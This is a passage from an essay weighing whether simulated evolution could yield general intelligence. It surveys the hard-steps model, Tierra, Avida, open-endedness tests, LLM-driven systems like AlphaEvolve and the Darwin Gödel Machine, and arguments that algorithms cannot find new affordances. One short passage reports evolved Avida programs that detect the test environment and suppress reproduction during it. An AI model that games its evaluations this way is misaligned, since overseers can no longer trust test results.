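Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that another model could overturn their result if it explained the long delays without rare chance events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They use evidence from biology and geology to examine whether the five most popular candidates for hard steps must have been improbable, but they don't calculate the probability of intelligence. The five candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

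Each of these transitions seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. Both patterns appear to fit the hard-steps model well, but a transition can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have made it and then died out. One group of algae acquired its photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and its descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. An amoeba called Paulinella did something very similar around 100 million years ago and has only three known photosynthetic species. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that the transition had happened twice.

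The first lineage to make a transition may also prevent others from repeating it, either by taking the available niches or by changing the planet. Early life could have outcompeted any newer forms, and it eventually filled the air with oxygen, destroying the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues attribute the long delays mainly to this slow rise in oxygen. Complex cells probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4 percent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached only after about half of Earth's history. Humans need more than half of today's level, judging by the highest altitudes where people live permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of Earth's history. Intelligence may have appeared late because the planet was unsuitable for it earlier.

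This is a good answer to Carter, who found it hard to think of any reason for a long delay, but it does not fully explain the dates. Oxygen cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began. By some estimates there was enough of it for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, and humans did not appear until 400 million years after the air became suitable. The rise in oxygen must also have been likely, or the explanation would only replace unlikely biological steps with an unlikely geological one. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this, and they say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. They suggest testing it by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars.

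*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that their criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's "Grabby Aliens" model of alien civilisations, which relies on hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the alternative but still treats the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks.

Delays caused by oxygen are encouraging for the evolutionary argument in two ways. First, a programmer doesn't have to wait for an atmosphere to change, so the long history of life would overstate how much searching evolution had to do. Second, such delays leave less time in which hard steps could have occurred. If the steps towards intelligence could start only 400 million years ago, t is 0.4 billion years and T is 1.5 billion. Two hard steps would then have about a 7 percent chance of finishing as early as they did, compared with 64 percent if they could start 4.4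 billion years ago.

### Where extreme luck could still be hiding

Combining the animal evidence with the dates gives a different answer for each stage.

| Stage | Was extreme luck necessary? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life and complex cells | Possibly | All intelligent animals share these ancestors |
| First neurons and basic brain design | Possibly | Octopuses, birds and mammals inherited them from the same source |
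| Early nervous systems to crow-level cognition | Unlikely | Separate lineages developed memory, learning and tool use |
| Crow- or ape-level cognition to human level | Possibly, but probably in no more than one step | Only humans completed it, and the time was short |

Engineers can skip the first stage, and luck in the second matters only if their models of neurons leave out something essential. The last stage remains the most troublesome because it is the only one with no second example in nature.

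If the last stage needed no special luck, it was a fairly small search. Six million years is about 250,000 generations, which at an average population of 100,000 gives 25 billion lives. At 10^24 FLOP for each 30-year life, simulating all the brains would take 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP, or about 40 years of world energy use on current chips. That is still far too much, but it is ten million times less than the lowest estimate for all of brain evolution. If the stage succeeds only once in a million attempts, the expected total is only about ten times less than that estimate.

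## What evolution in computers has produced so far

Counting lives and FLOP is a valid way to estimate the computation needed to rerun evolution only if selection in a computer keeps producing new abilities, as it did in nature. Researchers have tested this on a small scale since about 1990, mostly in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the properties of living things in software, robots or chemicals.

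### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described one of the first such experiments. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main animal groups appeared. He thought a fitness function written by a programmer could never be as creative as natural selection, so his system, Tierra, had programs compete for memory and processor time instead.

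Ray wrote the first program himself. It was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied its instructions into the block one by one and started the copy as a separate program. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. When it was 80 percent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Mutations were random changes to single bits. A program could read and run another program's code but not overwrite it.

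That last rule made parasites possible. The ancestor marked key places in its code with short patterns, and a single flipped bit could turn the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45. The offspring had no copying routine, but it could run the routine of a complete program nearby. Because it was shorter, it had an advantage as long as hosts were common. Programs that survived in other ways evolved later.

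| Program | Length (instructions) | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, and the first parasites died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Could live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and made any parasite that ran its code copy the hyper-parasite |
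| Social program | 61 | Could copy itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and took over their processors |

Parasites also kept the population varied. Ray switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes remained. When he repeated the test with one parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

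Nobody had programmed these strategies, so Tierra is good evidence that selection in a computer can produce new ones. But all of them were ways of getting copied, and several worked by doing the same job with less code. In Ray's longest runs, which favoured neither small nor large programs, lengths stayed around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. The communities kept changing after that, but their programs did not get much longer. When selection favoured large programs, lengths usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, although one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Length does not measure ability, however, and Ray reported no program that had evolved to do anything besides reproduce.

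The runs were also very short. The longest lasted 2.86 billion Tierran instructions, which would take about two days at the speed Ray gives for his larger computers. A plateau after two days does not show what a far longer run would do.

### Stepping stones in Avida

The ability to solve problems did evolve in Avida, a later system in which the researchers rewarded it. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution produces features that need many parts working together. The digital organisms were circular programs built from 26 kinds of instruction. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. Each population started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor and stayed at that size because every newborn replaced an existing organism.

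Organisms needed processor time to reproduce, and they got more of it by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings. Their only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both input bits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, so they had to build the other functions from it. The most complex of the nine rewarded functions was EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever two strings match and 0 wherever they differ. For example, the inputs 1100 and 1010 give 1001. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions that move the data to the right places.

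The two simplest functions each doubled an organism's processor time, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions received 2^25, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none. Probably few animals have ever gained so much from a new ability.

Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward and let each population evolve for as long as the ancestor would have taken to go through about 16,000 generations.

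| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million for populations rewarded for all nine functions. But the shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write has 19 instructions, and the ancestor already contained three of them. Each of the other 16 could be any of 26 instructions, which gives about 4 × 10^22 combinations. Many different programs perform EQU, so the odds of finding one were better than this figure suggests, but none of the 50 populations did.

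When simpler functions were also rewarded, evolution could reuse their parts. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, the first organism to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. It needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the next mutation had depended on it.

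Lenski and colleagues expected critics to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good defence of Darwin, but it makes the experiment less encouraging for anyone trying to evolve a mind. The researchers chose Avida's functions, knew that the complex ones could be built from the simple ones, and set higher rewards for the harder ones, whereas nobody in nature had to decide that a patch of light-sensitive cells should be rewarded. An engineer would have to find a comparable series of tasks leading to general intelligence, or build a world that supplied one.

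The series does not have to be exact, though. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments where one or two simpler functions earned no reward, so no particular simpler function was essential. The 23 successful populations in the main experiment also reached EQU by different routes, which took between 51 and 721 mutational steps. If intelligence is similar, a wide enough variety of useful tasks might be enough, even if nobody knows the right path.

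But the list of rewards also set a limit. In the traced population, the descendants performed all nine functions from step 306 onwards. After that, an organism could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. Avida showed that evolution can reach a complex goal when people reward simpler steps towards it, but this experiment could not show evolution adding further steps of its own.

### Measuring whether evolution continues

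A system can keep changing without making progress, since it might lose old adaptations as fast as it gains new ones. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard devised evolutionary activity statistics to tell the difference.

The researcher chooses which components to count, such as genes, whole genotypes or species. Each component gets a counter that rises by one for every time step in which it exists. The total activity is the sum of the counters of all components present. If three genes have existed for 10, 40 and 50 steps, the total is 100. When a gene disappears, its count drops out of the total. If useful new genes keep arriving and the old ones stay in use, the total keeps rising.

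A useless gene can also survive by luck. To allow for this, researchers run a second population, called a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the original, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used these statistics to define three classes of evolving system, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They compared the fossil record of roughly the past 570 million years with Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and exchange genes. One of their two fossil collections covered 7,111 families. The number of families kept rising despite mass extinctions, which put natural evolution in the unbounded class. Echo never got beyond the bounded class,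 although the researchers varied its mutation rate and two other important settings across their whole workable range. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had found a similar contrast between the fossil record and two other programs, Evita and Bugs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs. Nature has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted. Recent rocks also contain more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Their definition of "unbounded" concerns what happens as time goes to infinity, which no finite record can show. Under that definition, a quantity that grows forever still counts as bounded if it grows only as fast as the square root of time. The safer conclusion is that diversity was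 still rising in the fossil record and had stopped rising in Echo.

### Has any program passed?

Geb, a virtual world built by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, has passed a test for unbounded evolution, with reservations. Neural networks control its organisms, up to 400 of them, which can turn, move, reproduce and kill one another. Genes specify how each network grows. *Passing the ALife test* (2001) reported 20 runs, one of which lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. In 17 of the runs, Geb's evolutionary activity kept rising well above that of its shadow, a matching run in which selection was random. Two of the others came close to extinction, and in the third a harmful mutation took over the only species.

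Channon did not consider the result conclusive. The shadow population drifted away from the real one, which made it a poor comparison. The test also used average activity, which can rise forever if a single old gene survives. When he used the median instead, the difference between Geb and its shadow seemed to level off, but he distrusted that result too because of the drift.

He then changed the method to reset the shadow regularly to match the real population. Geb still passed, according to Channon's *Improving and still passing the ALife test*. The revised test seems hard to fool. Two other researchers, Stout and Spector, tried to pass it with systems that were plainly unlike life, including evolution towards a fixed goal and towards goals that changed at regular intervals, and all of them failed. More than twenty years after Geb's first pass, Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo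 Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* still counted Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the revised test.

Geb's success is hard to interpret. Channon acknowledges that observing what the organisms are doing becomes increasingly impractical after the early stages. The 2001 version also capped the number of neurons in each organism, so Geb could pass the test without brains growing beyond that limit. The test measures whether adaptations accumulate, not how intelligent the organisms are, so a world could pass forever with organisms that never become cleverer than insects.

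A more recent candidate, the Tree of Life Simulation, did worse. Its agents live on a grid, eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, found that total activity appeared to keep rising in 8 of 20 runs. After correction with a shadow, none of the 20 passed, and new adaptive activity was almost always zero. The researchers judged the curves by eye and counted only genes, so they acknowledge that a test on individuals or species might turn out differently.

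Most evolving programs have levelled off or never shown much adaptation, and the one exception is hard to interpret. This is the main experimental evidence against the assumption that the same optimisation would work as well in a computer as in nature, but it is only moderate evidence because the worlds were small and simple. A single Avida population executed about 10^10 instructions, while the lowest estimate of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of brains was 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

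### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida team both wrote the first self-copying program by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and elsewhere asked whether one could arise without a designer. Their main experiment used about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes, in a very simple programming language where only a few of the possible bytes mean anything. The computer repeatedly did the following:

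1. Pick two strings at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the result as a program, which can overwrite its own code.
3. Cut it in half and return both halves to the pool.

The experiment used no fitness function or reward. At first the programs did very little. Then a string appeared, often suddenly, that copied itself over its partner, and its descendants took over the pool. This happened in about 40 percent of runs within 16,000 rounds. It could happen even without random mutations, because the programs changed one another's code.

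The result suggests that self-replication need not be a serious obstacle in a computer, even if the origin of life on Earth took extraordinary luck. But the choice of language matters. The main language in these experiments has instructions that copy a byte from one place to another, so a replicator can be very short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not see replicators arise spontaneously in SUBLEQ, another minimal language, where the shortest known replicators are much longer.

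Complexity, measured by how well a computer can compress the pool, rose sharply when replicators appeared. Replicators then competed, and sturdier versions replaced some of them. But the experiments did not show continued progress from copying to problem-solving, and nothing that evolved in them was comparable to Avida's EQU. This is little help to an engineer trying to build a mind, since writing a replicator by hand was never the difficult part.

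### When a language model proposes the changes

Blind variation can produce useful inventions when people supply the goal. Genetic programming evolves programs by mutating and recombining them. John Koza, a pioneer of the method, reported two patentable inventions from a run of about 29 days on a cluster of 1,000 processors. But random changes to code usually break it. AI Programmer, an evolutionary system by Kory Becker and Justin Gottschlich, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and more than six million for one that printed "I love all humans".

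In recent systems, a large language model generates the changes instead. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it automatically. The system gives the language model some earlier versions with their scores, and the model produces an edit. The system then tests the new version and keeps a varied collection of good programs as parents for the next round.

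AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

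The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues also presented in 2025, applies the idea to a coding agent, a language model together with software that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent rewrites this software, and the system tests each new version and keeps an archive. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems the agent solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent. The improvements included better editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions.

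Selection contributed to these results. In tests, AlphaEvolve performed worse without its evolutionary loop, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive. But neither system shows what blind evolution can do. A point mutation in Avida replaces one instruction with another chosen uniformly at random, whereas a language model suggests changes that a competent programmer might try, because it was trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. The search therefore starts from knowledge that took evolution and human culture a very long time to produce, and the count of rounds doesn't include that effort.

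The quality of the model also matters a lot. AlphaEvolve's results were worse when it used only a smaller language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its underlying model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 73 percent of a larger set of SWE-bench problems with only simple tools. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the newer model seems to have done better with simple tools than the older one did after 80 rounds of evolving the software around it.

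These systems are better evidence for the argument from problem difficulty, which concerns what engineers can do by any means, than for the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Even for the first argument the evidence is limited, because a person still has to supply a way to score results automatically. That is easy when the score is a count of multiplications and much harder when it has to measure general intelligence.

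Successors in 2026 can change some of the parts that were previously fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its own improvements, and found that some of the resulting changes also helped on other kinds of task. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training the language model during the search, and improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's answer to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This training makes the method less like natural selection, because gradient descent now adjusts the model that produces the mutations.

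*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Kumar and colleagues, is closer to Tierra. It uses Core War, a 1980s game in which programs try to disable each other in shared memory. A language model writes the programs, and each new one has to defeat the earlier champions, so the challenge changes as the programs improve. Over successive rounds, the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before. But programs from separate runs behaved increasingly alike, which suggests that they were approaching a similar all-round strategy instead of diversifying as Tierra's parasites and hosts had.

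## Why simulated evolution may stall where natural evolution did not

Experiments in evolving computer programs have mostly levelled off, whereas life on Earth has been producing new forms for billions of years. Some possible explanations are easy to set aside. Programming errors are unlikely to account for every plateau, because thousands of researchers have written evolutionary algorithms since the 1950s. A time limit on each fitness test gets around Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. People usually cannot prove that an evolved program is correct, but the same is true of most software they write by hand.

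Experiments with living organisms make a more radical explanation, that Darwin's theory leaves out something essential, unlikely. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into twelve flasks of sugar solution, and the populations have since gone through more than 75,000 generations. After 50,000 generations the bacteria were still getting better at competing with their ancestor. The gains had become smaller, but the curve that best fitted the data had no upper limit. Mutation and selection can evidently keep producing improvements in a laboratory, so the plateaus probably come from some difference between the programs and nature.

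### Does the world have to be rich?

Our ancestors evolved among changing climates, foods, predators and rivals, and every new species altered the conditions for others. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". A programmer has to write each feature of a simulated world, and running each feature takes computation. If the world is small and never changes, a population may solve all its problems, after which selection can favor little except faster copying.

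Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs tested a remedy in 2019. Their system, POET, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that must cross them. It mutates a course by changing, for example, the height of its stumps or the width of its gaps, and keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. Some of the resulting walkers completed courses that the researchers could not solve by training a walker on them directly.

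The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it eventually stopped producing new courses that its walkers could learn to cross. In 2020 the researchers used small evolving networks to generate the terrain instead, and new courses were still appearing when the run ended. This richer way of generating problems helped more than a longer run of the first version would have. But both versions produced only walkers, which shows that a steady supply of new problems can keep evolution going without leading it towards general intelligence.

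Continued adaptation does not always require a rich world, since Lenski's bacteria kept adapting in flasks that were about as simple as an environment can be. However, most of what they gained was faster growth on the same sugar.

Shulman and Bostrom think that a world designed to reward reasoning could work better than a copy of nature. AI programs already develop in abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and tournaments of simple games. A designed world also would not have to favour quick instinctive reactions or excellent eyesight, which matter a lot to a wild animal but may contribute little to the kind of mind an engineer wants.

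Later work supports part of this view. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It learned by gradient descent rather than evolution, but it still shows that a simple environment can pose hard problems. The rules fit on a few pages, and the difficulty came from an opponent that improved as fast as the learner did. Mathematics might be an even better environment, because it never runs out of problems and checking a formal proof takes little computation.

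Abilities gained in such a world may well not carry over to other tasks. For example, each trained copy of AlphaZero could play only one game. A world need not resemble nature to produce great ability, but nobody has yet evolved general intelligence in an artificial one.

### Fitness functions that run out or get exploited

Nobody writes a fitness function in nature, where what it takes to leave more offspring than others depends on rivals that are also evolving. A fitness function written by a programmer can run out of new abilities to reward, as it did in Avida once the organisms performed all nine rewarded functions. It can also reward something the programmer did not intend.

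Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once wanted to study evolution without the mutations that made organisms copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates levelled off for a while, then rose anyway. The inputs in the test environment differed from those outside, and the organisms had evolved to respond to the difference by not reproducing during the test. Each time a programmer closes such a loophole, selection still favours any mutant that can exploit another.

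One remedy is to let the tests evolve too. In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis tried to evolve procedures for sorting 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. When the test cases did not evolve, his best procedure needed 65 comparisons. When they did, gaining fitness if the procedures failed to sort them, the best procedure needed 61, one more than the best human design.

Evolving opponents can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or settle on one all-round strategy, as the Core War programs seemed to. Ray's Tierra had no explicit fitness function, yet its programs evolved no ability beyond getting themselves copied, so explicit fitness functions cannot be the whole explanation for the plateaus. Natural selection does not specially favour intelligence either, as the success of bacteria shows. An engineer needs a fitness function that does favour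 intelligence and leaves no easier way to score well, and nature provides no example of one.

### How genes describe a body

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and around 10^14 connections between them. It takes about 36 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a complete list would need about 3.6 × 10^15 bits. The human genome contains only about 6 × 10^9 bits, roughly 600,000 times fewer, so it cannot list every connection. Genes influence how cells divide, move and connect, and the body uses the same genetic instructions in many places.

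Some large changes to an animal's body are easy because a single gene can switch on the development of a whole structure. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Basel switched on one regulatory gene in parts of fruit flies where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the flies' wings and legs. The gene set off a process that thousands of other genes carried out. A mutation that affects such a switch can move or repeat a whole structure with its parts still working together.

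The genetic encoding is itself a product of evolution. Genes have duplicated and taken on new roles, and the genetic code tolerates many errors. About a quarter of single-letter changes to protein-coding DNA leave the protein unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable representation and developed before nervous systems. If he is right, an estimate that starts with the first neurons leaves out some of the earlier evolution that made brains evolvable.

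In most digital evolution, by contrast, the programmer chooses the encoding and it stays fixed. An Avida organism can rearrange its 26 kinds of instruction but cannot invent another. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* notes that evolutionary algorithms tend to produce solutions that are limited in complexity and less robust than natural organisms. It compared different instruction sets in seven environments. Two changes to the instruction set helped in most environments, but most of the others had no consistent effect. The choice of encoding therefore matters, but these results do not show that a better one would remove the plateau.

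Engineers can copy nature's approach. Geb's genes, for example, control how a neural network grows instead of listing its connections. Engineers can also let a language model propose changes instead of making them at random. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have improved real programs this way, so much of the trouble probably came from random mutation, rather than from useful programs being too scattered to reach through a series of small changes. But language models learn from human work, and nobody has shown that digital evolution can develop an equally good source of changes without it.

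### Population and time

The number of births limits which mutations are likely to appear in a population. Suppose a useful mutation has a one in a billion chance of occurring at each birth. In a population of 3,600, as in the Avida experiment, it would take about 280,000 generations to appear on average. If the benefit requires two such mutations in the same birth, the chance falls to one in 10^18 and the average time rises to about 280 trillion generations. Among 10^19 insects, the same double mutation would occur about ten times in every generation. A programmer can raise the mutation rate, but if it is too high, mutations destroy useful traits faster than selection can restore them.

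An innovation can take a long time to evolve even in a large population. In Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which ordinary *E. coli* cannot do, after about 31,000 generations. His group then restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. The ability evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it easier to evolve. If the experiment had stopped after 16,000 generations, about the length of the Avida runs, the ability would not have appeared.

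Neural networks are another reason to take scale seriously. Researchers knew most of the basic methods by the 1990s, but the networks did not clearly beat other approaches to recognising speech and images until around 2010, when far more data and computing power were available. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the earlier results that the method was wrong. But networks tended to improve as researchers made them larger, which was a reason to keep going. When an evolving population has stopped improving, researchers need a separate reason to think that a larger one would keep improving.

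### Parts with uses nobody planned

Lenski's flasks contained citrate because a standard recipe included it to help the bacteria take up iron, not to feed them. Living things often evolve new uses for materials that are already present, as these bacteria did with citrate. The lens of a duck's eye, for instance, is made partly of an enzyme that helps process sugar elsewhere in the body. The enzyme happens to be transparent and stable enough to work in a lens.

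Selection can make use of any property of a real molecule, including the many that play no part in its present role, but a simulated molecule has only the properties that follow from what a programmer wrote. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex came across an example of this difference in 2002 while using an evolutionary algorithm to connect real transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One successful circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from a nearby computer, instead of generating its own signal. This solution could not have evolved in an ordinary simulator, which contains no radio waves from neighbouring computers.

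Engineers can therefore get some of chemistry's advantage by evolving physical devices, but then every test has to run in real time. They can also add more physics to a simulation, though they don't know beforehand which details will be useful.

### An argument that no algorithm can do it

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that algorithms cannot discover truly new uses for things, however much computing power they have. Their central term is "affordance", which means an opportunity or obstacle that a situation presents to an agent with goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. The argument runs roughly as follows:

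1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only combine or deduce things from the objects, properties and relations that it starts with.
4. So no algorithm can find a truly new affordance.
5. So AGI is impossible for any system that works purely by algorithms, and simulated evolution can never be truly open-ended.

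Their main example is the engine block of a car. It could also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and someone could crack coconuts on its corners. No one can infer that it will open a coconut just from knowing that it holds down paper. A planning program could work this out only if it had suitable facts, such as that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts break when they hit such corners. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of Lego, where a vast number of combinations are possible but all of them depend on how the bricks fit together. A person with sticky tape and a cutter is not limited to those combinations.

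They think a robot would have the same problem. It might bump into the engine block and detect a hard edge, but it could not know that the edge mattered. If opening the coconut took several such discoveries, the robot could not tell after each one that it was getting closer. They argue that organisms in Avida could exploit new sources of food only because the programmers had already made those sources edible.

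Roli and colleagues also consider programs that surprise their makers. They argue that even when a chess program finds moves no human expected, the moves still follow from the rules. Deep learning can find patterns nobody specified, but people chose the data and the measure of success. Roli and colleagues leave open whether machines made from living cells could escape the limitation.

The argument overlooks that a program may reach outcomes people cannot list. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit* (2011) proves that in simple formal models of evolution, no algorithm can decide, for every possible state of a population, whether evolution will ever reach it, unless evolution is "progressive" in a technical sense. But these models follow definite rules, so a computer can run them even when nobody can list the results in advance.

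Evolution under fixed formal rules doesn't have to run out of improvements either. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes a formal system from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in which the organisms are programs. A mutation survives if it leads to a better approximation of Ω, a number whose digits encode which programs eventually stop. No program can produce all the digits, so there is always room for improvement. However, a real computer could not run Chaitin's procedure exactly, because it could not always tell whether a mutation would ever finish running, and ever better approximations of one number are a narrow kind of novelty.

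### Would the argument rule out simulating physics?

Hurricanes can form in a weather model from its equations for air, water and heat, even if its programmers wrote nothing about hurricanes. Similarly, a programmer could in principle simulate the atoms of a person, a coconut and an engine block without writing anything about what engine blocks are good for. If the simulated person swung the coconut against a corner of the block, the shell would still crack.

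Roli and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they accept that an algorithm can find whatever is implicit in its starting rules. If cracking the coconut is implicit in the laws of physics, real organisms also use only what is implicit in those laws, so they have no advantage over the simulation. If it is not implicit, an algorithm has produced a truly new use, and their conclusion that algorithms cannot do so is false.

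Roli and colleagues could reply that no computer can simulate an organism's physics accurately enough. Known physical laws don't seem to rule out such a simulation in principle, but nobody has proved that a computer could reproduce everything an organism does. The Church-Turing thesis does not settle the matter, because it is only the claim that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that follows definite steps. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020) takes the thesis to limit computing systems inside living things, but does not claim that a computer can simulate every biological process. It does demand strong justification from anyone who thinks that computation in organisms escapes the usual limits. Showing that nobody can write a complete list of uses, as Roli and colleagues do, does not provide that justification.

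Even a crude physics simulation can allow uses of objects that its designers did not plan. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades. Later, seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them across the floor to reach the hiders. The researchers had not realised this was possible. The move was implicit in the rules, as Roli and colleagues would presumably say, but nobody had listed it as a use for a box.

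A weaker version of their argument still holds. Simulating every atom would take far more computation than anyone could obtain, and any simpler world leaves out possible uses that might have mattered. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar distinction in his reply to a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain's complex workings. Rapaport answers that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. A practical impossibility would still stop an engineer, but the difficulty applies only if AGI requires a perfect model of a brain or a faithful copy of nature.

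### Does a mind need something at stake?

Roli and colleagues also think organisms are special because they have goals of their own. The parts of a cell produce and maintain one another. For example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. An organism has to keep this going to survive, so things can be good or bad for it, and in this sense it has goals. Roli and colleagues think a program has none of its own, because nothing matters to it. Jaeger returned to the argument in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026) presented the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

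As part of this argument, Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replies that a language model does have such a history in its trained weights and in the text it is processing. This is a fair answer to the claim as worded, since networks with different training respond differently to the same question, but it does not show that a network maintains itself as a cell does.

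It is less clear why finding new uses should require self-maintenance. Lenski's bacteria came to use citrate without having to recognise it as an opportunity. A copying error placed a gene for taking up citrate next to a genetic switch that was active in oxygen, and selection favoured the cells with this new arrangement. The bacteria were alive, but the mutation that opened up the new food was blind, and programs can undergo mutations of that kind too.

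Goals from outside may be enough for a robot too. According to *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), an agent has to learn affordances for itself, because they depend on its body as well as its surroundings. It learns a kind of world model, which predicts how the agent's actions will change the world. A robot with a good world model and an assigned goal of opening a coconut could compare the predicted effects of many actions before trying any. It would not need a list of uses for engine blocks, but its model would have to be accurate for objects and actions it had never combined.

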